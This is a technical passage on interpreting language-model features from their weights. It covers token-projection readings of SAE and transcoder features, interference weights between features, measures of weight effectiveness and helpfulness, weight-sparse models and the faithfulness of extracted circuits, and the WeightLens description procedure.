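Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested whether the encoder vector would produce better token lists than the decoder vector. On 64 features from Llama-3.1 8B, descriptions from the decoder vector and the unembedding matrix passed the input test 27% of the time, against 16% for those from the encoder vector and the embedding matrix. One would expect the opposite, since the encoder vector determines when a feature fires. But the sample was small, and the 95% intervals overlap (17–39% and 8–27%). The features also came from all depths of the model, so the average could hide an advantage for the encoder vector in early layers. The group used only the decoder vector from then on.

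### How many features have a coherent token list

Liu and Deng kept both readings and measured them layer by layer in SAEs trained on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked how many features are "semantic", meaning that the tokens in the feature's top list belong together. With hundreds of thousands of features, there were too many lists to read by eye, so they chose three metrics from 23 candidates.

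The first is Levenshtein similarity, which compares spelling. The Levenshtein distance $d$ between two tokens is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The metric divides this by the length of the longer token, subtracts the result from 1, and averages over all pairs among the top $k = 10$ tokens:

$$\frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \frac{d(t_i, t_j)}{\max(|t_i|, |t_j|)}\right)$$

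Turning *owsky* into *kowski* takes two edits, and the longer token has six letters, so their similarity is $1 - 2/6 \approx 0.67$. The tokens *oglu* and *zyk* have no letters in common and score 0.

The second metric is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the same ten tokens. It is high when the model represents the tokens similarly, even if their spellings differ.

The third is entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread over the top 100 tokens. A softmax converts the scores into proportions $p_i$ that add up to 1, and the entropy is

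$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy is close to 0 when one token has nearly all of the total, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$ when all 100 tokens have equal shares.

A feature counts as semantic if both similarities are high enough and the entropy is low enough. None of the three metrics has a natural cutoff, so Liu and Deng inspected features at various values and set each cutoff at the metric's median in one representative layer. They used a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model for the decoder reading and an early layer for the encoder reading, then applied the same cutoffs to every other layer.

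The top output tokens for one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest". The feature passes easily, with Levenshtein similarity of 0.315 (above the 0.195 cutoff), cosine similarity of 0.424 (above 0.332) and entropy of 0.084 (below 0.550). Another feature that passes promotes "your" in several languages.

The table shows the percentage of features that passed all three tests, averaged over layers.

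| Model | Decoder vector with unembedding | Encoder vector with embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0 | 24.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 8.9 |

These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. When Liu and Deng lowered the similarity cutoffs to the 25th percentile and loosened the entropy cutoff to match, the decoder figure for Gemma-2-2B rose from 24.0% to 50.4%. When they tightened the cutoffs by an equivalent amount, it fell to 9.9%. The results therefore can't establish that a quarter of SAE features are semantic independently of the chosen cutoffs.

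Requiring features to pass all three tests can also exclude some sensible ones. The names of the planets are related in meaning but spelled differently, so a planet feature could fail on Levenshtein similarity alone.

On the encoder side, unlike the decoder side, a feature can pass the entropy test with scores spread nearly evenly over its top 100 tokens, because the cutoffs for the three models lie between 4.597 and 4.605, almost at the maximum. The test still separates features in the calibration layer, since half of them fall on each side of the median.

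The pattern across layers is more reliable than the averages. In both Gemma models, and with both readings, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end.

In Llama, by contrast, the decoder pass rate is close to zero in the early layers and climbs to over 50% in the last one. The encoder pass rate starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. Around layer 11, both are below 1%. Liu and Deng conclude that early features in Llama specialise in recognising input tokens and late ones in predicting output tokens.

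Changing the cutoffs had little effect on the shape of the decoder curves. Between the 25th and 75th percentiles, their rank correlation with the original curves never fell below 0.95. The encoder curves were less stable, with a minimum of 0.72 over the same range.

### Tied and untied embeddings

Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to how each one stores its vocabulary. The Gemma models have tied embeddings, which means that one matrix serves for both input and output:

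$$W_U = W_E^T$$

In a model with tied embeddings, a token's embedding is also the direction that raises its logit. Llama-3.1-8B has untied embeddings, so each token has an input vector and a separately trained output vector.

An early feature might recognise the word "freezer" and write a vector close to that word's embedding back into the residual stream. If the model's embedding and unembedding weights are tied, projecting the feature's decoder vector through the unembedding gives "freezer" a high score. If they are untied, the output vector for "freezer" may point in a different direction, in which case the top-scoring tokens form no coherent pattern. Reading the encoder vector still works because it is compared with the input embeddings.

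The U-shape in Gemma would then combine two groups of features, one near the input and one near the output, that Llama's separate matrices keep apart. It also follows that the top output tokens of an early Gemma feature may partly reflect the word it recognises, not only a word it helps to predict.

Even with tied embeddings, the two readings agree only if the feature's encoder and decoder vectors point in similar directions, which they did not in the example of "election" and "year". In the Gemma-2-9B SAEs, the average cosine similarity between a feature's two vectors is about 0.8, dropping to about 0.55 in early layers. In the Llama SAEs, it is substantially lower at every depth.

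The explanation is plausible, but the Llama and Gemma models differ in more than their embeddings. Their SAEs also came from different groups and have different numbers of features. A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice, once with tied and once with untied embeddings.

Transcoders may show the U-shape less clearly, even in a tied model. Training an SAE to rebuild its own input encourages a feature's encoder and decoder vectors to align. A transcoder's target differs from its input, so training encourages this alignment less. Liu and Deng did not study transcoders, so their pass rates may not apply there.

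### Checking the lists against a judge and against the model

To check the three metrics, Liu and Deng used another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, as a judge. For each model and reading, they chose eight layers, and from each layer they drew 1,000 features that passed all three tests and 1,000 that failed all three. They gave the judge only each feature's top five tokens and asked whether those tokens expressed one coherent meaning.

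Agreement averaged 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Here, that corresponds to the same verdict on about 92% of features. But the sample left out features that passed one or two of the tests, which are the ones a judge and a set of cutoffs would be most likely to disagree on.

The other check was on the model's behaviour. The decoder reading predicts that a feature raises the logit of its top token when it fires, so switching the feature off should change that logit. Liu and Deng tested 100 semantic features in each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. The procedure for each feature was as follows:

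1. Take the prompt that activates the feature most strongly and cut it off at the token where the activation peaks.
2. Run the model normally and record the logit of the feature's top output token.
3. Run it again with the feature's activation set to zero, and measure how much the logit changes.
4. Repeat the test with a matched feature from the same layer. The matched feature must fail all three semantic tests, have a decoder vector of nearly the same length, and fire at the same position in the same prompt.

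The semantic feature changed the logit more than its matched feature did in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for matched features. In Gemma, the largest effects came in the last layers tested, which have few layers after them to alter the feature's output.

This is good evidence that the direct links in the weights still hold when the model runs. But the comparison with matched features is less demanding than it looks. It uses the logit of the semantic feature's own top token, which there was no particular reason to expect the matched feature to affect. The features were also matched on the length of the decoder vector but not on activation strength. Each semantic feature was at its peak, while its match only had to be active, so some of the difference may come from stronger activation. The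 score is the absolute size of the change, so it doesn't confirm that removing a feature lowers the logit, as the reading predicts.

Neither check tests what makes a feature activate. Setting an activation to zero removes the feature's output, so it tests only the decoder side. Liu and Deng acknowledge this and rely on the judge for the encoder reading, but the judge assessed only whether the tokens belong together. Testing whether those tokens activate the feature requires running them through the model, as WeightLens does in its validation step.

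### Where the readings weaken

A coherent list from the embedding projection is evidence of a direct link between those tokens and the feature, but the feature may not activate on them in real text. Sorting the scores always produces a top ten, even if no token in the vocabulary could activate the feature by itself. The bias may outweigh the embedding's contribution, and context can keep the feature inactive on a high-scoring token.

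Both readings are also limited to what single tokens can express. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of features that respond to a position in the text, which no list of words naturally describes. A feature without a coherent token list may still have an important function, such as directing attention in the next layer, which Liu and Deng studied in their second experiment.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on the unembedding projection captured a feature's effect on the output least well in early layers and gradually improved with depth. An early feature may act mainly by activating later features, and the projection does not capture this indirect effect. *Query Lens* (2026) extends the logit lens to include effects that pass through later parts of the model. It combines these with a reading of the encoder and reports coherent token patterns for features that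 otherwise remained uninterpretable.

The embedding projection, by contrast, is less informative in later layers, where the token's embedding is only a small part of a feature's input. A late feature can still depend on the current token without responding to its embedding. For instance, an early feature may fire on the token and write a new direction into the residual stream, and the late feature may respond to that direction. The late feature's encoder vector would then have a large dot product with the early feature's decoder vector and one near zero with the embedding. The embedding projection can therefore look like noise even for a feature that fires on a single word, such as "all".

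## Reading connections between features, and why strong ones can be noise

When a late feature depends on a word only through an earlier feature, the virtual weight between the two captures the link. With a complete table of virtual weights, researchers could describe each feature by looking up what feeds into it. In practice, the table also contains many large weights that do nothing useful.

### A wiring diagram for every input

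An attribution graph shows how features influenced one another on a single prompt. The table of virtual weights would show which features can influence one another directly on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this table to a connectome, a map of all the connections in a brain.

The comparison is slightly too favorable because the table covers only direct connections through the residual stream and omits those that pass through attention heads.

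The table is also too large for anyone to read in full. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model has 10 million features. If these are split equally among the layers, the table has over 40 trillion entries. The obvious shortcut is to look only at the largest weights, but that works only if large weights are the important ones.

### Why unrelated features end up connected

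Two unrelated features should have a virtual weight of zero, which requires the earlier feature's decoder vector to be perpendicular to the later feature's encoder vector. A stream with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and transcoders usually have many more features than that. Features therefore overlap in the stream, and so do the connections between them, which Olah and colleagues call weight superposition. Some of the virtual weights are interference weights, which don't help the model and exist only because so many connections share a small stream.

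A small example shows how large these weights can be. Suppose a network has five features, A to E, and the next layer only has to copy each one. Ideally, each feature would have a virtual weight of 1 to its own copy and 0 to the other four. But the stream between the layers has only two dimensions. Olah and colleagues found that small networks trained on this kind of task can arrange the five directions as a regular pentagon. The virtual weight is then the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for a feature and its own copy, 0.31 for neighbours (72° apart) and −0.81 for the rest (144° apart).

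| | Copy of A | Copy of B | Copy of C | Copy of D | Copy of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| **B** | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| **C** | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| **D** | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| **E** | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

Only five of the 25 weights are useful to the network. The other 20 are interference, and ten of those are about four-fifths as large as the useful ones.

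Rearranging the directions can move this interference around but can't remove it. With $n$ features, $d$ dimensions and a weight of 1 from each feature to its own copy, the average square of the unwanted weights is at least

$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}.$$

For five features in two dimensions, the minimum is 3/8, which the pentagon meets exactly. For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the minimum corresponds to a typical unwanted weight of about 0.06. But there are almost 17 million unwanted weights, and they vary in size. If the directions were random, a few would exceed 0.3.

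Biases and the ReLU let a network tolerate this. When only A fires, at strength 1, the copies of B and E each receive 0.31 and the copies of C and D each receive −0.81. A bias of −0.31 on every copy keeps all four inactive, but it also reduces A's copy to 0.69.

The arrangement fails when B and E fire together. Their vectors sum to a vector of length 0.62 exactly in A's direction. The copy of A receives 0.62 and fires, while the copies of B and E receive only 0.19 each and don't. The next layer therefore registers A, which was absent, instead of B and E. If B and E seldom occur together, this error adds little to the training loss, so training exerts little pressure to remove the weights that cause it.

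In the pentagon, a reader could pick out the useful weights because they are the largest. Olah and colleagues also built a harder case, in which a network had to represent 128 features in 16 dimensions and reproduce a pattern of random connections between them. In that network, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The group had noticed a similar overlap for a base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) feature in a real one-layer language model.

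One way to define interference precisely is to compare each virtual weight with the weight the model would have if it had room for every connection. Another is to remove the weight and measure whether the model gets worse. These methods can give different answers, since a weight may differ from its ideal value and still be useful, and both take a lot of compute to apply to a large model.

Retraining may also help distinguish useful weights from interference. When the group trained a toy network twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. The group presents all of these results as preliminary, and toy networks with known features are much easier to check than language models.

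### Strong weights between features that never fire together

In a larger language model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the features with the largest virtual weights to and from it had no clear relation to games.

To find out whether this was typical, they sampled 1,000 features involved in addition problems, an equal number from each layer. They ran the model on about 150 million tokens and recorded which connected pairs ever fired on the same token. Even above the 99.9999th percentile of positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that never fired together, so those weights had no effect on an active feature in that sample.

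The group treats this as suggestive rather than conclusive, because the sample may have missed the rare tokens on which a connection matters. Large negative weights are even harder to judge, because if an earlier feature always prevents a later one from firing, the two never fire together, however important the connection is.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to correct the weights using records of when features fire. For an earlier feature $i$ with activation $a_i$ and a later feature $j$ with activation $a_j$, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

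$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}.$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all tokens in a dataset, and $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ equals 1 when the later feature is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the earlier feature's average contribution to the later one while the later one is active. Dunefsky and colleagues had already used this measure with ordinary transcoders.

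ERA treats a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so the group also defined a target-weighted version (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens where the later feature fires strongly:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

Suppose that in a sample of ten tokens, a later feature fires on two, at strength 1 on one and strength 3 on the other. The corrections would treat three earlier features as follows:

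| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | When it fires with the later feature | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 | At strength 2, when the later feature is at 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| R | 0.5 | At strength 2, when the later feature is at 3 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

By virtual weight, P looks twelve times as important as the others. Both corrections remove it, and TWERA also ranks R above Q.

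When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game-name feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. The list kept the most interpretable connections from the original ranking, including another game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee, and dropped many unrelated ones.

But neither correction can be computed from weights alone, because both use averages that come from running the model on a dataset. This brings back the problems of activation-based descriptions. Rare features may fire too few times to give a reliable average, and a connection's score depends on the text. For example, the ERA between two features can differ between legal documents and computer code, even though their virtual weight is the same.

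Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values because the connected features often fire strongly together. A high value may therefore reflect how much two features occur together more than how much one affects the other. Both measures also handle inhibition badly, because when one feature completely suppresses another, the connection between them scores zero.

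The group had more success when it limited the analysis to features active during addition. It ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable without any correction. For example, features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 connect to features that promote numbers ending in 5, and so do features for adding numbers ending in 7 and 8.

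This approach uses prompts only to choose the features and leaves the weights unchanged. It suits arithmetic because researchers can list every problem in the domain and see exactly when each feature fires. Outside such domains, Ameisen and colleagues found most direct connections between features hard to understand.

### Measuring what each weight does

A large virtual weight between features that never meet is probably useless, but that alone doesn't show that a weight makes a model worse. Turner and colleagues tested this directly in their one-layer transformer, which they trained on English text and code. The transcoder for its MLP layer has 4,096 features, and the inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions. The model's 331 million virtual weights fall into six families:

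| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to output logit | 21 million |
| Token or position to feature | 21 million |
| Feature to output logit | 17 million |
| Token or position, through an attention head, to output logit | 84 million |
| Token or position, through an attention head, to feature | 84 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions to attention score | 105 million |

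With only one layer, no feature feeds into another, but all these connections pass through the same 256-dimensional stream, so crowding affects them all. The weights from tokens to logits are especially good evidence of this because both ends are ordinary tokens, so any interference there can't come from a badly trained transcoder.

Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. If $a$ is the list of contributions a weight makes to the logits and $p$ is the list of output probabilities, then

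$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $\text{Var}_p$ is the variance with each token weighted by its probability. The score approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's outputs with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the logit of token $j$, it becomes

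$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source.

Under this formula, a large weight can have almost no effect, because a very unlikely token stays very unlikely when its logit is raised. Suppose the source has a weight of 3 to a token whose probability is 0.0001 whenever the source is active, and a weight of 1 to a token whose probability is 0.2. With $s = 1$, their scores on those inputs are about 0.00045 and 0.08, so the smaller weight has nearly 180 times the effect.

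Effectiveness doesn't show whether the change improves the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues therefore also measured helpfulness, the average increase in the model's loss when they remove the weight. A positive value means that the weight helps, and a negative value means that the model would predict better without it. For weights that lead directly to a logit, the exact formula is

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}(j = t)\big],$$

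where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. For a positive weight, the logarithm is negative, because the weight takes probability away from other tokens. The remaining term is the reward for raising the right token, and it is zero whenever $j$ is the wrong one.

### A harmful weight and a useful one

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". However, the largest virtual weight on the direct route from "IN" to the output leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. The reward term for this weight is therefore always zero, and whenever the weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse.

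If training could have set each virtual weight separately, making this one large would not have helped reduce the training loss. Turner and colleagues therefore attribute its size to weight superposition. They believe it is the first interference weight anyone has identified in a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss.

The model still predicts "E" because other contributions keep the probability of "utions" low. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first, "E" came second, and "utions" was no longer near the top. The other leading tokens were also plausible capitalised endings.

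By contrast, a feature for Chinese text can be understood correctly from its largest weights alone. The strongest positive weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the byte sequences that begin Chinese characters, while the strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European" and "fran". Sorting by effectiveness hardly changes this list.

Effectiveness isn't a perfect filter either. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the weights to Arabic tokens down the list, but some of the most harmful weights stay near the top, among the helpful ones. A harmful weight can be effective because a wrong prediction changes the output as much as a right one.

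To see how common each pattern was, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from the six families. The least effective weights barely changed the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Weight size separated helpful from harmful weights less clearly and less consistently than effectiveness did.

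The size of a virtual weight is therefore an informative but unreliable guide to importance. A method that keeps only the largest weights, as WeightLens does with outliers, can recover a real connection like those of the Chinese feature or a spurious one like "utions", and we can't tell which from the weights alone.

The tests that do reveal it need a lot of data. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness, and a billion to estimate helpfulness in the random samples. They needed so many because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and its average effect is close to zero. Neither measure scales easily to the largest models.

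The model may also have had more interference than a fully trained one. It was trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. In the toy networks of Olah and colleagues, longer training made the useful weights match perfectly between runs and gave the interference weights a more regular structure. Longer training might change how much interference a language model has, but the shortage of dimensions would remain.

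### Removing the noise leaves too many weights

If interference were the only obstacle, removing it should leave a small, readable set of connections. Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

| Share of virtual weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
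|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.01 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%, and an increase of 0.07 lowers it by about 7%. So removing most of the table harms predictions only a little. Removing the smallest weights instead harmed them far more at every level of pruning.

Even after the 85% cut, 50 million virtual weights remain for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Cutting the table to about the size of the original model, roughly 1% of the virtual weights, sharply reduced performance.

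A better filter probably wouldn't solve this. In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Even when Turner and colleagues counted only the weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero, tens of percent were helpful. A filter that kept all the helpful weights would keep tens of millions.

The table looks more manageable under a less strict standard, because helpfulness is very unevenly distributed. The top 2.4% of all weights would account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness in the sample. Applied to the whole table, that is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. Keeping 99% of the total would take 13.6% of the weights. These figures assume that the effect of removing several weights is the sum of their individual effects, which Turner and colleagues doubt.

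The same sample suggests that harmful weights do fairly little damage overall, since the helpful weights' scores total about 13 times those of the harmful ones. Confusing weights like "utions" make individual lists hard to read, but the large number of weights that each help a little is a bigger obstacle to a complete wiring diagram.

Turner and colleagues attribute this to the basis, meaning the units in which they describe the model. The same computation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. For example, if the model treats all French word endings alike, a table with a separate row for each ending repeats a rule that could be written once, in a single row for the whole group. They also note that several of their transcoder features are polysemantic and that the four attention heads probably are too.

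This explanation fits the results, but nobody has yet found the better basis. Some of the model's computation may also involve so many small effects that no short description of it exists. Researchers also disagree about which units to start from. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they use neurons to trace circuits. But their result is about how many units are needed to explain particular behaviours, and it doesn't establish that a complete table of weights between neurons would be readable.

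### Training transcoders to have fewer connections

Another response is to limit the connections during training, so that there is less to filter afterwards. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, trained transcoders whose features may each depend on only a limited set of earlier ones. A mask, learned alongside the features, multiplies every virtual weight by 1 or 0, and a penalty pushes most of the mask towards 0. After training, two features are connected either on every input or on none, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

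The features also have to stay faithful to the original model, since a heavily restricted network might reproduce the same activations by different means. At each training step, Drori ran the transcoders twice, once on the model's real activations and once using only the permitted connections. The loss rewarded accurate reconstruction in both runs and agreement between them. He added SAEs for the attention layers so that connections through the heads' OV circuits are also sparse. The attention scores still come from the original model, and the method doesn't explain them.

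Drori tested this on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. In the version he examined most closely, a typical live feature had about 100 incoming connections. Many features and connections made sense, including one feature that fires on capitalised words after "of", but others did not, and one had no recognisable pattern.

Reconstruction got worse as Drori allowed fewer connections, and it was poor even when he allowed all of them, because errors built up from layer to layer. Accuracy also suffered because many features never fired. The same happened in transcoders and SAEs that he trained in the standard way, so the mask was not the main cause, but the problem was worse when features could use only the permitted connections.

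He doubted that the connections gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of standard SAEs, and expected an obvious improvement only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature. That number is hard to reach partly because sparse dictionaries often divide a concept too finely, which is another form of the problem of basis. A later feature that responds to animals may need separate connections to features for elephants, lizards, cats and hundreds of others, when one animal feature would have been enough.

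### Training models with mostly zero weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the language model itself. The OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few of the stream's coordinates, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them. The model needs no transcoder, because its neurons and coordinates serve as the units.

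To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One task is to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has nine connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One detects that it is a quotation mark, and the other distinguishes double from single. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

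Gao and colleagues considered how many connections someone would have to sort through to find a circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task. They were optimistic about the quotation-mark circuit, whose main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, nine of which belong to the circuit. They judged that a circuit for closing nested lists would probably be difficult to trace without data from the task. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and parts they left out of their simplified account have another 1,217.

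Gao and colleagues used the list circuit to correctly predict mistakes by the full model. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. They also expected an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment to cause errors, and it did.

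For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. In early experiments, they linked a sparse model to an existing ordinary one so that changes to a readable feature in the first would carry over to the second. This worked at least partly on two simple tasks.

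Most weights in these sparse models still lack a simple explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for the inputs on which removing a weight changes a model's predictions. They had a language model briefly describe those inputs, then checked each description on new text. In two sparse transformers, 12 to 31% of weights had a single short description that passed this check, a higher share than in two ordinary transformers. The test is fairly demanding because the description has to cover the whole training distribution, not just one task. But it also requires a corpus and an explainer model, so even here the weights were not readable on their own.

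### Small circuits can be misleading

A small circuit is useful only if it works the way the full model does. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated OpenAI's approach on three tasks in ordinary English. He confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one task, and that these circuits look interpretable. But he also found several signs that the circuits can misrepresent the model.

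Drori began with a nonsense task. In the normal version, the model has to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went out," with "she", or with "he" if the name is male. Drori changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The normal task needed only about 10 units, so the method does distinguish real abilities from invented ones to some extent, but it can also produce a circuit for something the model doesn't do.

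Circuits for real tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head found the name by attending to it strongly. In the extracted circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining units responded to names and almost nothing else. Some units also changed function, including one that identified questions only in the extracted circuit.

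The clearest failure involved sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can succeed on these without using the first name, by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. The full model could not have been using that shortcut, because it gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender. But many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

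Drori blames the search procedure, not the sparse training. His version also set removed units to zero, whereas OpenAI's set them to their average activation. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that it had made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues had also checked that deleting a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task. This is evidence that the model uses those parts, but not that it uses them the way the isolated circuit does.

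The problem arises because the search directly rewards any small set of units that gives the right answers, including sets whose errors cancel. Turner and colleagues ranked each virtual weight by its effect in the complete model, which makes such cancellation less likely. But they also judged the pruned tables by their loss, and a low loss doesn't guarantee that the surviving weights produce the same predictions as the complete model in the same way.

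## WeightLens: an automated procedure for describing features

For each transcoder feature, WeightLens uses only the largest weights, and only to propose tokens for the validation step, so it doesn't need a complete wiring diagram. The description it produces is a short list of tokens. Before WeightLens, Dunefsky and colleagues had manually compared interpretations of the weights with activating text for a few features of GPT2-small.

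### The two assumptions

WeightLens assumes that a connection in the weights is meaningful only if it is a statistical outlier, much larger than the others. The assumption allows for outliers that are not meaningful, so it is compatible with large interference weights. It is harder to reconcile with the many small weights that Turner and colleagues found helpful in their one-layer transformer. A feature that depends on hundreds of modest connections could have no outliers.

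The other assumption is that a feature should activate on a token regardless of context if the weights strongly support that token and it fits the concept the feature represents.

WeightLens drops a candidate token if it does not activate the feature when given to the model alone, because this shows that the token doesn't activate the feature in every context. Passing the test is less conclusive, because the feature may activate on a token that doesn't fit its concept, or on a token alone but not in a sentence.

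### The steps

WeightLens starts at layer 0 and works upwards, since the description of a later feature can draw on the descriptions of earlier ones. For each feature, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the feature's embedding projection, and keep the tokens whose scores are outliers.
2. Compute the virtual weights from the features in each earlier layer, and keep the earlier features whose weights are outliers. Add the tokens from their descriptions to the list of candidates.
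3. Run the model on each candidate by itself, and discard every token that does not activate the feature.
4. Reduce the remaining tokens to their dictionary forms, so that "walks" and "walked" both become "walk". This is called lemmatisation.
5. Optionally, compute the unembedding projection, and add the output tokens whose scores are outliers.

To decide what counts as an outlier, WeightLens converts each score $s$ into a z-score,

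$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. If the token scores for a feature have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a token that scores 1 has a z-score of 5. For tokens, in both the embedding and the unembedding projection, the cutoff is 4 in GPT-2 and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For connections to earlier features, it is 3.

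A feature in layer 0 has no earlier features to inherit from, so all its candidate tokens come from the vocabulary. A feature in layer 20 can inherit tokens from features in any of the 20 earlier layers. It can also inherit a token indirectly, for example from a layer-9 feature that inherited it from a layer-0 feature, but the token has to activate every feature in the chain. Inheritance lets WeightLens find tokens that a late feature responds to only through earlier features.

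Because z-scores are relative, they work against broad features. Consider an idealised feature that gives one high score to a share $p$ of the vocabulary and a score of 0 to everything else. Each high-scoring token then has a z-score of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

which is above 4 only if $p$ is less than 1/17, or about 2,950 of GPT-2's tokens. A feature that fired on every capitalised word would have no outliers by this measure, however reliably it fired.

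Lemmatisation shortens the descriptions because token-based features often respond to several forms of the same word. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe it as a lightweight alternative to tidying up with a language model. But it can make a description too broad. If only "plots" activates a feature, the lemmatised description is "plot", which wrongly suggests that the singular activates it too. Word fragments such as *owsky* have no dictionary form, so lemmatisation has little effect on them.

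The optional output tokens describe what the feature does after it fires. WeightLens has no validation step for these tokens, so they may include chance outliers. In one version of the method, GPT-4o mini turns the input and output tokens into a sentence. Its prompt contains a warning that the output tokens may include unrelated terms or programming jargon, and an instruction to ignore them if they don't form a coherent group.

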